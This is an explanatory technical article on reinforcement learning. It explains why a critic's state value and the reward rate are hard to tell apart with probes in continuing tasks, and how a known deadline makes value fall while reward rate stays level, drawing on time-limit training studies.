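# Using known deadlines to tell an agent's value signal from its reward-rate signal

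## State value, reward rate and why a steady task cannot separate them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its reward rate is the average reward it collects per time step, and its state value is the reward it can still expect to collect from its current state. The two have different uses, but in a task that goes on unchanged they rise and fall together so closely that a number inside a trained network that matches one will usually match the other.

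### The basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, such as one that runs a parcel sorter. At every time step it is in some state (what is on the belt), takes an action (which bin to open) and receives a reward, which is a single number (here 1 for a parcel in the right bin and 0 otherwise). An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as one shift at the sorter. Tasks with no natural end are called continuing tasks. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the routing of internet packets and the cooling of a data centre as examples.

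The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, so three parcels sorted right, wrong and right give a return of 2. In a continuing task this sum can grow without limit, so it is common to give later rewards less weight. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, the same three parcels give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

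State value is the return, discounted or undiscounted, that an agent can expect from a state if it keeps behaving as it does. If a sorter never errs and has three parcels left before the belt stops, its state has an undiscounted value of 3. Many agents learn to estimate state value, and the part that outputs the estimate is called the critic. *Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015) explains that the critic is so named because it criticises the actions that another part, the actor, selects. If the sorter's critic outputs 90 for the current belt, its estimate of the discounted future reward is 90.

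*Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) gives the standard definition of the reward rate as the limit of the expected reward over the first n steps, divided by n, as n grows and the agent's behaviour stays the same. A sorter that gets nine parcels in ten right has a reward rate of 0.9. Relative value measures how much better or worse a state is than average. It is the sum of future rewards after the reward rate is subtracted from each. A belt full of clearly labelled parcels has a positive relative value, and a belt of torn labels has a negative one. The mean over all the states that the agent visits is zero. Other authors call relative value differential value or bias.

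### How discounted value contains the reward rate

Suppose an agent receives the same reward r at every step, forever. Its discounted value is r + γr + γ²r + …, which sums to r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the value is 100 times the reward rate. Rewards in the distant future still count a little, but half of the total weight falls on the next 69 steps, by the effective horizon formula in Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006).

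Few tasks give the same reward at every step. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent loops through three states, from A to B to C and back to A. It receives a reward of 3 on the move from A to B and nothing on the other two moves, so its reward rate is 1. At γ = 0.99, the state values are about 101 in A, 99 in B and 100 in C. Each value includes 100, which is the reward rate divided by 1 − γ. The remainders of +1, −1 and 0 depend on where the agent is in the loop: in A the reward comes with the next move, and in B the agent has just received it. If γ drops to 0.8, the values fall to 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. The common part is now 5, while the remainders change little, to 1.15, −1.07 and −0.08.

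The general statement, which goes back to work by David Blackwell in 1962, is

v(s) = r/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s)

where v(s) is the discounted value of state s, r is the reward rate, h(s) is the relative value of the state, and e(s) is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. It holds for continuing tasks in which the long-run average does not depend on where the agent started. Only the first term grows as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has an example in which the best behaviour earns 7 per step, which puts a base level of 700 under every state value at γ = 0.99.

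Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, quote a bound on the difference between rescaled value and the reward rate for an agent that behaves optimally. The value of any state, multiplied by 1 − γ, differs from the reward rate by at most 1 − γ times the gap between the highest and lowest relative values. In the three-state loop that gap is 2, so at γ = 0.99 the rescaled values must lie within 0.02 of the rate. They are 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. Naik, Shariff and colleagues show that the mean state value, with each state weighted by the time the agent spends in it, equals r/(1 − γ) exactly for every γ below 1, so the mean rescaled value equals the reward rate.

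The match does not depend on this particular way of discounting. Hutter allows any bounded sequence of rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. He proves that if the average reward and the rescaled discounted value both have long-run limits, those limits are equal.

These results concern exact values, but a trained agent has only estimates. The estimates usually behave much as the formula predicts. The *Reward Centering* experiments include a queueing task in which an agent accepts or turns away customers of differing priority. The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates a value for every action in every state. For the states it met late in training, its highest action values came to 26.57 at γ = 0.9 and 267.91 at γ = 0.99. Wan and colleagues put the best performance on this task at close to 2.7 per step, for which the formula gives 27 and 270. At γ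 = 0.999 the formula gives about 2,700, but the learned figure was only 1,434, presumably because the estimate was still climbing when training stopped.

The exception is an algorithm modified to subtract a running estimate of the reward rate from each reward before learning from it. With this change, the learned values never exceeded 0.51 at any discount factor. An agent trained this way has value estimates without the large common term, because a separate estimate holds the reward rate. Most of what follows applies to the ordinary case, in which the critic's output includes that term.

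### Why comparing steady tasks does not help

With γ = 0.99, an agent's state values lie near 20, 50 and 100 in three continuing tasks with reward rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 per step. If each task has three equally common states with relative values of −1, 0 and +1, as in the loop above, the correlation between reward rate and state value across the nine combinations of task and state is 0.9997. The correlation would still be 0.97 if the relative values were ten times as large, or if γ were 0.9 and the relative values were unchanged.

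Changing how much reward the agent receives does not separate state value from reward rate either. If the experimenter adds a constant c to every reward, the reward rate rises by c and every state value rises by c/(1 − γ). A harder task that yields less reward lowers both.

Within a single task, value changes slightly from state to state, while the long-run reward rate by definition does not. In the loop, value divided by 100 drops by 0.02 when the agent collects its reward and moves from A to B. But the agent's own estimate of its reward rate would also change if it is a running average of recent rewards. If each update closes one hundredth of the gap between the estimate and the latest reward, the same reward raises the estimate by 0.02. Because the two move in opposite directions, a precise enough measurement could tell them apart, but it would have to resolve differences of one or two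 per cent against whatever else varies in the network. If the reward is the same at every step, relative value is zero everywhere and even this difference disappears.

### What this means for a probe

A neural network's activations are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to compute some quantity from those activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to studies of language that tested whether researchers could extract properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from one layer of a network. A linear probe for reward rate multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. If it works, it outputs 0.5 while the agent is in a task that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The researcher fits the weights on some recordings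 and then checks the output on recordings held out of the fitting.

Suppose the network has an accurate signal of state value but no signal of reward rate. A probe fitted to predict reward rate on the three tasks above can output value divided by 100, which differs from the true rate by at most 0.01 and accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of its variance. Testing the probe on held-out recordings from the same tasks, or on new tasks of the same kind with rewards of 0.3 or 0.8, cannot reveal the mistake, because value and rate are just as tightly linked there. Similarly, a probe meant to detect value can instead pick up reward rate.

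An experiment on image recognition illustrates how easily this happens even when the link is much looser. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars, in the activations of a widely used image network. For each object they also trained a second probe, replacing the pictures of the object with pictures that did not contain it but that the first probe had wrongly flagged. On held-out pictures, these deliberately wrong probes reached an average accuracy of 74 per cent, against 81 per cent for the ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes for each object also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.44 between the probes for sink and toilet, two objects that share a setting.

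Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues distinguish two ways a linear probe can fail, and the distinction applies directly here. If a network represents neither the quantity in a linearly readable form nor anything correlated with it, the probe does badly and the researcher notices. If the network instead represents something correlated with the quantity, the probe does well and the researcher has no reason to investigate further. In their images, the correlated features were things like surroundings, which predict an object only some of the time. State value predicts reward rate almost perfectly across steady tasks, so the problem is likely to be worse.

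A steady task cannot separate value from reward rate even if the network represents both. Some researchers use sparse probes, which force most of the weights to zero, to look for the few units that matter. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes the known tendency of the Lasso, the usual method for fitting such probes, to select arbitrarily from a group of correlated features. If one unit tracked value and another tracked rate, the fit could settle on either, so the selected unit would be poor evidence about what the agent uses.

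### Why the difference matters

A reward-rate signal measures how much reward an agent is getting per unit of time, and a value signal measures how much reward is still to come. The agent can use reward rate to decide how quickly to act and value to decide which state to move to. In an example from Lloyd and Dayan, an animal presses a lever for a reward and can choose how quickly to press. Pressing faster carries a larger penalty, which they set at c/τ for a press that lasts τ seconds. Pressing also forgoes the reward the animal could have earned elsewhere in that time, which is the reward rate ρ multiplied by τ. The sum c/τ + ρτ is smallest when τ = √(c/ρ), so an animal whose reward rate is four times as high should take half as long over each press. The reward rate cannot help the agent choose between two states it might move to, because it is the same for both.

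Behaviour in a continuing task does not show whether an agent relies on state value or reward rate. Lloyd and Dayan show that in the discounted version of the lever problem, value multiplied by 1 − γ takes the place of the reward rate, ρ. An agent that hurries when a task is highly rewarding could therefore be using either one. The same ambiguity arises in neuroscience. An earlier theory held that the slowly changing level of dopamine in a part of the rat brain represents the reward rate. Experimenters then found that dopamine climbed steadily as rats approached a reward, and Lloyd and Dayan propose that this signal could be rescaled value, standing in for the rate.

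The argument so far assumes a task that never ends. Naik and colleagues note that their decomposition fails in episodic problems, where the rewards stop and a long-run average is no longer defined. A known deadline is a time limit that the agent can observe or work out, after which no reward counts. It makes value and reward rate diverge. If an agent earns steadily up to the deadline, its reward per step stays the same while the reward still to come shrinks, so a signal of value should fall as the deadline nears and a signal of reward per step should not.

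## Theory: what a known deadline does to value and to reward rate

### Steady reward in a single state

Suppose the parcel sorter earns the same reward r at every step until the belt stops. With k steps left and no discounting, it can still collect rk, so its state value falls in a straight line and loses r with every step. With a discount factor γ, the remaining rewards are worth r + γr + … + γ^(k−1)r, which sums to

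v_k = r(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

This is the value of the endless task, r/(1 − γ), minus the part that comes from rewards after the deadline. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) define state value for time-limited tasks in the same way, as a function of the state and the time left. They add that γ = 1 is safe here because the sum has finitely many terms and so stays bounded, although keeping γ below 1 remains common.

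For r = 1 the values are:

| Steps left | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 393.6 | 500 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99, the value stays on a plateau near 100 for most of a long episode. It falls to half the plateau only 69 steps from the end, which is the effective horizon from Hutter's formula. In a 1,000-step episode, it is still above 90 after 770 steps. Each step lowers the value by 0.007 when 500 steps remain, by 0.37 when 100 remain, and by close to 1 at the very end.

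If the agent is more short-sighted, its value falls even later. At γ = 0.9, the value stays above half of its plateau until seven steps remain, and a recording that stops 50 steps before the deadline would show no visible fall. An agent that does not discount has no plateau. Hutter gives its effective horizon as half the time left, so its value halves whenever the time left halves.

Value falls late even when rewards are not constant. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, study values that count only the next h steps. The value with no steps left is zero, and the value with h steps left is the expected next reward plus γ times the next state's value with h − 1 steps left. This value differs from the value with no deadline by at most γ^h R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards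 between −1 and 1, a deadline 500 steps away therefore cannot shift the value of any state by more than 0.66.

### Several states

Most tasks have better and worse states. Take a task with two states, where A pays 1 per step and B pays 0, and a fair coin decides after every step which state comes next. The reward rate is 0.5. With one step left and no discounting, the value is 1 in A and 0 in B. With two steps left, an agent in A collects 1 now and 0.5 on average at the last step, which makes 1.5, and an agent in B can expect 0.5. Every further step adds another 0.5, so

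v_k(A) = 0.5k + 0.5 and v_k(B) = 0.5k − 0.5

The common part, 0.5k, is the reward rate times the time left. The remainders, +0.5 and −0.5, are the relative values of the two states. As the time left drops from 100 steps to 1, the common part drops from 50 to 0.5, while the gap between A and B stays at 1. The time left accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance in value over the last 100 steps, but only 40 per cent over the last three, where the rest comes from whether the agent is in A or B. At the last step, value equals the expected next reward, so a value signal and an immediate-reward signal are the same there.

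The general result rests on one property of relative value, which *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) uses in a short proof. The expected reward in a state equals the reward rate, plus the relative value of that state, minus the expected relative value of the next one. If one adds this up over k steps, all the relative values in between cancel, which leaves

v_k(s) = kr + h(s) − E[h(s′)]

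where r is the reward rate, h is the relative value and s′ is the state in which the agent finds itself when time runs out. In the coin-toss task the agent is equally likely to finish in A or in B, so the last term is zero and the simpler formula is exact. In other tasks the two relative-value terms together can never exceed the gap between the highest and the lowest relative value.

The identity requires a finite number of states, fixed behaviour, and rewards and transitions that do not depend on time. It reduces to "k times the reward rate plus relative value" only if its last term also approaches zero as k grows. Van der Wal (2010), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, proves that it does under two further conditions. First, the agent's behaviour must lead it into a single set of states to which it keeps returning. With two such sets, one rich and one poor, there would be no single reward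 rate. Second, its visits to these states must not follow a rigid cycle.

The three-state loop from the previous section, with its reward of 3 on the move from A to B, violates the condition about cycles. The agent's value is 9 in A with nine steps left, 6 in B with eight, 6 in C with seven, and 6 back in A with six. The value drops by 3 on each move from A to B and is otherwise constant, so the difference between it and kr + h(s) does not go to zero, however distant the deadline. The slope is still the reward rate of 1 per step when measured over complete loops.

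An agent that plans for the deadline may change its behaviour as the time left shrinks, and then the result for fixed behaviour does not apply. For an agent that always acts optimally, Richard Bellman showed that the best achievable total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, k, if every transition has a positive probability. Ronald Howard conjectured that subtracting k times the best reward rate from this total leaves a number for each state that settles as k grows. Brown proved only that this number stays bounded. *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems* (Schweitzer and Federgruen, 1977) gives the exact condition for it to settle whatever payoff the agent receives for its final state. Among the rules of behaviour that achieve the best rate, at least one, possibly a randomised one, must avoid cycling through states with a fixed period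 and must keep returning to every state that any of the others keeps returning to. Otherwise, for some final payoffs, the number ends up repeating with a fixed period.

Brown's weaker result is enough to tell value from reward rate. If the remainder is bounded and the reward rate r is positive, value must fall by about r per step over any long enough stretch. If the reward rate is negative, value rises towards the deadline instead. For example, an agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step has a value of −100 with 100 steps left and −1 with one step left.

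Discounting changes the formula but not the idea. Pardo and colleagues split the value of an endless task into the rewards before a time limit and the discounted value of the state at that limit. Rearranged, this gives the value under a deadline as

v_k(s) = v(s) − γ^k E[v(s′)]

where v is the endless value. In the coin-toss task at γ = 0.99, v is 50.5 in A and 49.5 in B, with a mean of 50. The value of A is therefore 32.2 with 100 steps left, 5.3 with ten and 1 with one.

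All these formulas assume that the agent gets nothing for the state it finishes in. Van der Wal's version allows a terminal payoff, such as the worth of the stock left in a warehouse. A payoff of q adds γ^k q to the value of a state with k steps left. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, a terminal payoff of 100 exactly replaces the rewards that the deadline cuts off, so the value stays at 100 until the end even though the agent knows the deadline.

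### Why the agent must know the deadline

Suppose the task has no fixed length but ends after each step with a constant chance p. The agent collects r now and continues with probability 1 − p, in which case its expected future reward is the same as before. Without discounting, its value satisfies v = r + (1 − p)v, so v = r/p. At p = 0.01 and r = 1, the value is 100 at the first step and after 500 steps. A constant chance of ending therefore has the same effect on value as a discount factor of 1 − p. If the agent also discounts, the two factors multiply, and at γ = 0.99 the value is 50.3 throughout. De Asis and colleagues mention earlier work that makes the same connection in reverse, by treating the discount factor as a function that ends the sum.

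A fixed time limit has the same flattening effect if the agent cannot see it. Pardo and colleagues explain that such an agent can only treat timeouts as chance events, because it cannot distinguish states that differ only in the time left. How likely a timeout appears in a given state depends on the agent's behaviour. If an episode lasts T steps and the agent never leaves its initial state, the probability of a timeout there appears to be 1/T per step, but if the agent always leaves at once, it appears to be zero.

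The flat value that such an agent learns depends on the method. Suppose a task has one state, a reward of 1 per step, no discounting and a hidden limit of 100 steps. An agent that averages the complete returns it observes from each step learns a value of 50.5, the mean of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. An agent that bootstraps, updating each estimate towards the next reward plus its own estimate for the next state, learns a value of 100, which would be correct if the episode had a constant 1 per cent chance of ending at each step. Neither value changes as the deadline approaches, so the first is approximately right only midway through the episode and the second is right only at the start.

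The agent's input need not include a clock. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the time limit never varies, elapsed time is sufficient, and the agent could count the steps itself. An agent that knows only the distribution of episode lengths can still estimate the time left. If the length of an episode is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, an agent that counts steps can expect 50.5 more steps at the start and 25.5 more once it has survived 50. With r = 1 and no discounting, its value falls by 0.5 per step, half as fast as under a known deadline of 100 steps.

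Value can even go up as time passes. If half of all episodes last 10 steps and half last 1,000, the expected length is 505 steps. An agent still running after the tenth step can be sure of 990 more. Its value nearly doubles at that point, with no change in reward per step. The change in value thus depends on how the agent's expected time left changes, and only a known deadline guarantees that this time shrinks by exactly one with each step.

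### Four quantities called reward rate

So far "reward rate" has meant the long-run average. Other quantities share the name, and some of them move near a deadline. In the coin-toss task without discounting, they compare with state value as follows:

| Quantity | 100 steps left | 10 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average of past reward | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
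| Long-run average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected remaining reward divided by time left | 0.505 in A, 0.495 in B | 0.55 in A, 0.45 in B | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| Worth of one extra step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State value | 50.5 in A, 49.5 in B | 5.5 in A, 4.5 in B | 1 in A, 0 in B |

The running average depends only on past rewards, so a deadline cannot affect it unless the agent's rewards change first. If each update closes one hundredth of the gap to the latest reward, the average in the coin-toss task fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The average can still drift for reasons unrelated to the deadline. If the agent resets it to zero at the start of each episode, a constant reward of 1 brings it to only 0.63 after 100 steps at this update rate. In a short episode, the average therefore rises while value falls.

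The long-run average reward does not depend on the time left, but a deadline complicates its definition. Pardo and colleagues describe a common convention that treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state with zero reward forever. Under that convention, the long-run average of every finite task is zero. To be useful, the average must instead be defined as what the agent's present behaviour would earn per step if the task continued.

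The expected remaining reward divided by the time left is the average reward over the remaining steps, which Hutter gives as a possible goal for an agent with a limited horizon. With constant reward and no discounting, this average equals r through the last step. With several states, it equals r plus a correction, (h(s) − E[h(s′)])/k, which grows as k shrinks. Averaged over A and B, it stays at 0.5, but in either state alone it drifts away from 0.5 in roughly the last ten steps. Discounting causes a larger distortion. At r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted value divided by the number of steps left is 0.20 with 500 steps left, 0.63 with 100 and 0.96 with ten, so this "rate" rises towards the deadline although the reward per step is constant.

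The worth of one extra step is how much value would rise if the deadline were one step later, v_(k+1)(s) − v_k(s). Without discounting, this worth approaches the reward rate as k grows, under the conditions given above for the general formula. Van der Wal uses it to calculate the best reward rate, which always lies between the lowest and highest worth of an extra step across the states.

His inventory example shows how quickly the figures converge. A warehouse holds up to seven items, and once a week the manager may order a batch of five for a fixed cost of 20. Each item left at the end of the week costs 1, and each missed sale costs 10. Extending the plan from one week to two adds between 2.23 and 10.50 to the expected cost, depending on the stock. The eighth week adds between 6.53 and 7.19, and the twentieth adds about 6.83, the long-run cost per week, whatever the stock. The worth of an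 extra step can therefore vary a good deal from state to state when the deadline is close.

With discounting, the agent gives the extra step little weight while the end of the episode is distant, because the step comes at the end. For constant reward r, the extra step is worth rγ^k with k steps left. At r = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.007 with 500 steps left, 0.37 with 100 and 0.90 with ten. A signal of this kind would rise steeply towards the deadline, while the long-run average stays flat and value falls. So the prediction that a reward-rate signal stays level holds for the long-run average and for a settled running average, as long as the agent's behaviour does not change. It holds for the other two only without discounting, and in a task with several states, only on average or at some distance from the end.

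### A single reward at the end

Value falls because the agent has already collected some of the rewards, so they no longer count toward future reward. If the only reward comes at the end, value does not fall for this reason. Without discounting, and with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a state is the probability of success from that state. A teaching page, *The Gambler's Problem*, gives a standard example without a deadline, in which a gambler bets to try to reach 100 dollars and the value of each amount of capital is the probability of getting there.

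Such a probability always equals the average of the levels it may have one step later, so its mean over many episodes is the same at every distance from the deadline. It rises towards 1 in successful episodes and falls towards 0 in the others, so a researcher who records only successful episodes would see value rise as the deadline approaches. With discounting, the mean rises too. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 at the last step has a value of 0.007 with 500 steps left, 0.37 with 100 steps left and 1 at the end.

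Time pressure does lower value if the agent stays where it is. In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars problem, a driver behind a slow queue gets a reward of 1 only on reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but it causes a collision with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and stays put in the remaining tenth of overtaking attempts. With one step left, the driver should overtake, for a value of 0.8. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. With three steps left, the value is 0.95. If the car stays stuck there, the value falls from 0.95 to 0.9 to 0.8, but in most episodes the car also moves closer to the exit, which raises the value.

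Another of their examples, the Last Moment problem, reverses the pattern of the steady task. An agent in state A can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every further step, so the best plan is to wait in A and jump at the last step. Without discounting, the value of A stays at 1 from 500 steps left to one step left, while the reward per step is zero until it rises to 1 with the jump at the deadline.

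### When the best behaviour changes near the end

The waiting agent also illustrates a wider problem, which can occur even when reward arrives throughout the episode. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that with a finite horizon the best action may depend on both the state and the time left. With an endless horizon, there is always a best rule that does not depend on time. De Asis and colleagues encounter the same problem when they train an agent for many horizons at once, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next.

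Suppose an agent can either earn 1 per step at home or make a five-step trip that pays 10 on return. Trips earn 2 per step, so they are better when there is time to finish them. With four steps left, a trip is worthless because the deadline comes before the payment. An agent that starts with 104 steps and makes its trips first completes 20 of them and spends the last four steps at home. Its value falls from 204 to 4 during the trips. When it switches to working at home, its earnings per step also drop, from 2 to 1, and so does the long-run average reward of its current activity. If it had no work at home, both would drop to zero. An accurate reward-rate signal would therefore also fall near this deadline.

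In Van der Wal's warehouse problem, the best rule also changes near the deadline. The best long-run rule is to order a new batch whenever the shelf is empty. With one or two weeks left, a new batch no longer pays for itself, so the manager should leave the shelf empty and accept an expected 10.50 a week in missed sales, about one and a half times the long-run weekly cost of 6.83.

The change in behaviour may be confined to the end of the episode. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) reviews a turnpike theorem for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Each such task has a number K*, the turnpike integer, such that the best rule stays the same while more than K* steps remain and depends on the time left only within the last K* steps. The paper also proves the theorem for tasks without discounting. K* does not grow with the length of the episode, so longer episodes have a longer stretch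 of constant behaviour. In the warehouse, the deadline affects behaviour only in the last two weeks, whether the plan covers 20 weeks or 200.

Value and reward rate are clearly distinguishable only while value is falling and behaviour is still constant. With γ = 0.99 and an endgame of 20 steps, this period lasts about 200 steps, during which value drops from roughly 90 to 18 per cent of its plateau while the reward rate stays constant. With γ = 0.9, value is still at 88 per cent of its plateau when the same endgame begins. Nearly all of the fall then coincides with the change in behaviour, so a signal that falls in those 20 steps could reflect either quantity.

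## Training experiments: which agents learn values that fall with the time left

Pardo and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps in the simulated task InvertedPendulum. Only some agents received the time left as part of their input. The critics of these time-aware agents accurately learned how value declines towards the limit, linearly without discounting and exponentially with it, matching the formulas in the previous section. The critics of the other agents learned a constant value.

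In the current version of the task, according to the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* page, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. The episode ends early if the pole tips further. Versions before the fifth also gave the reward on the step when the pole fell, but this makes no difference in an episode that runs to the limit. An agent that never drops the pole therefore receives 1 per step, while its undiscounted value falls from 1,000 to 1.

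The observations give the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, but nothing about the time. Good behaviour is also much the same at step 10 and at step 990. In the last few steps the agent could let the pole start to tip without losing any reward, but it would gain none either, because it would still get 1 per step.

The experiment tests only half of the prediction. Pardo and colleagues plotted the output of the critic, which is trained to estimate state value. Their agents had no separate estimate of reward rate, so the experiment could not test whether one would stay level.

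### How the time left enters the network

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains an actor and a critic together. Pardo and colleagues made an agent time-aware by adding the time left, scaled to between −1 and 1, to its observations. In a 1,000-step episode, this number changes by 0.002 per step. At γ = 0.99, half the fall in value comes in the last 69 steps, so the critic has to fit the steepest part of the curve within 7 per cent of the input's range.

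Without the time left as an input, the network cannot distinguish states that differ only in the time left, a problem known as state aliasing. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates aliasing with two doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a tiger. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there permanently in the dark, and it earns 1 per step if the room holds the treasure. A critic that receives only the current observation must give both dark rooms the same value, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The agent can still act perfectly because it chooses a door while outside, where it can tell left from right. In the pole task, each observation of the cart and pole can likewise correspond to up to 1,000 different values, but the agent can balance the pole well without knowing them.

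### Three training rules

A critic that bootstraps moves each estimate towards a target, which is the next reward, r, plus its discounted estimate for the next state. The three rules that Pardo and colleagues compare differ in the critic's input and in how they calculate the target at the time limit.

In time-aware training, the target for state s with k steps left is r + γv(s′, k − 1), where s′ is the next state. With one step left, the target is just the reward r. In the pole task at γ = 0.99, the critic first learns a value of 1 for states with one step left. The value with two steps left then settles at 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and correct values spread backwards from the deadline.

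If the agent has no time input and its training treats timeouts as real endings, the target is r + γv(s′) on most steps and r at the limit. States that look the same therefore receive conflicting targets. If the agent never drops the pole, the target is 1 + γv in 999 of every 1,000 updates and 1 in the other. The estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.999γ), which is 91 at γ = 0.99. An agent that averages complete returns would estimate 90. PPO mixes the two kinds of target, so its constant estimate should be close to these figures. Without discounting, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about two, as in the previous section's example.

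Timeout bootstrapping uses the target r + γv(s′) even at the time limit, and uses r alone only when the pole falls. Pardo and colleagues recommend it for tasks that have no natural time limit, where the experimenter resets the agent periodically only to vary its experience. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the value estimate settles at 100, the solution to v = 1 + 0.99v. Without discounting, the equation becomes v = 1 + v, which has no solution, and the estimate would grow indefinitely.

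For an agent that never drops the pole, the rules imply these critic outputs at γ = 0.99:

| Input and treatment of the timeout | 500 steps left | 100 steps left | 10 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time left in the input, timeout is an ending | 99.3 | 63.4 | 9.6 | 1 |
| No time input, timeout is an ending | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| No time input, timeout bootstrapping | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
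| Time left in the input, timeout bootstrapping | undetermined, probably near 100 | undetermined, probably near 100 | undetermined, probably near 100 | undetermined, probably near 100 |

The combination in the last row is easy to create by accident. The agent never acts with zero steps left, so training never updates the critic's output for that input, and nothing forces it to be zero. If that output is v₀, every curve of the form 100 + (v₀ − 100)γ^k satisfies all the updates. The correct decline requires v₀ = 0. A network is more likely to give nearly the same output for zero steps left as for one, and then the only consistent solution is a flat 100.

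A critic's value estimate can therefore stay flat before a deadline purely because of how the agent was trained. A signal that stays level in such an agent could still be state value, so it is worth checking first that the critic's value estimate falls.

Pardo and colleagues ran all three rules on a small grid with two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other with a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stayed put. The agent that could not see the time and treated timeouts as endings always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. The agent with timeout bootstrapping headed for the 50-point goal from everywhere, which is the best plan without a time limit.

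From a cell two moves away from the larger goal, the true value at γ = 0.99 is 47.5 with two steps left and 0 with one step left. Their formula for the time-unaware agent gives an estimate of 31.3 in both cases.

### What time-aware agents do differently

In the Last Moment problem from the previous section, the agent should wait and then jump for its reward at the final step. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent without a clock cannot learn this plan for any episode longer than one step, and that its best policy is never to jump. They also trained PPO agents on the Queue of Cars, starting nine slots from the exit. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its overtaking to its position and the time left. The standard agents learned fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that varied by random seed.

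A third example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward mainly by moving forward. In episodes of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. It would have fallen had the episode continued. Agents without the time input did not learn this, and one trained without discounting stayed in place to collect the small reward for remaining upright. Hopper is a worse task than the pole for separating value from reward rate because the time-aware agent's behaviour changes near the deadline, and its reward per step probably does too.

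Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO with and without the time input on 19 simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds. At γ = 0.99, the standard agents, which lacked the time input, often kept pace at first and then levelled off. Their explanation is that a better agent falls less often and so reaches the time limit more often, which produces more conflicting targets. Without discounting, the standard agents often failed badly. This difference fits the size of the conflict in the pole task. At γ = 0.99, the correct value stays near its plateau for most of the episode, so a constant of 91 is a fair approximation, but without discounting the correct values for the same view of the pole range from 1 to 1,000.

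An agent without a time input may still have a critic whose values fall with the time left. Pardo and colleagues note that the observations may contain clues to the time, such as how far a robot has travelled, and that an agent with a memory may be able to compensate for the missing input. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) reports that robot policies with memory learn to treat elapsed time as progress.

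### Good scores do not show that the values fall

Timeout bootstrapping helped in tasks that continued beyond the training limit. A Hopper agent trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues also trained an agent to push a cube to a series of targets in 50-step episodes. When tested over 1,000 steps, it far outperformed standard PPO. Its success is consistent with a critic that ignores the training limit, whereas the deadline test requires a critic whose values fall as the limit approaches.

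Later studies disagree about how much the way timeouts are handled affects performance. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated control tasks. Handling the time limit specially made no apparent difference, probably because the limit was as long as 1,000 steps, and the paper advises not bothering with it for long limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that timeout bootstrapping improved performance significantly, particularly for two simulated walkers, Ant and HalfCheetah, that reach the limit more often. It calls the technique critical for learning accurate action values. The learning method may explain part of the disagreement, since errors in estimated action values have more effect on an agent that uses those values to choose its actions.

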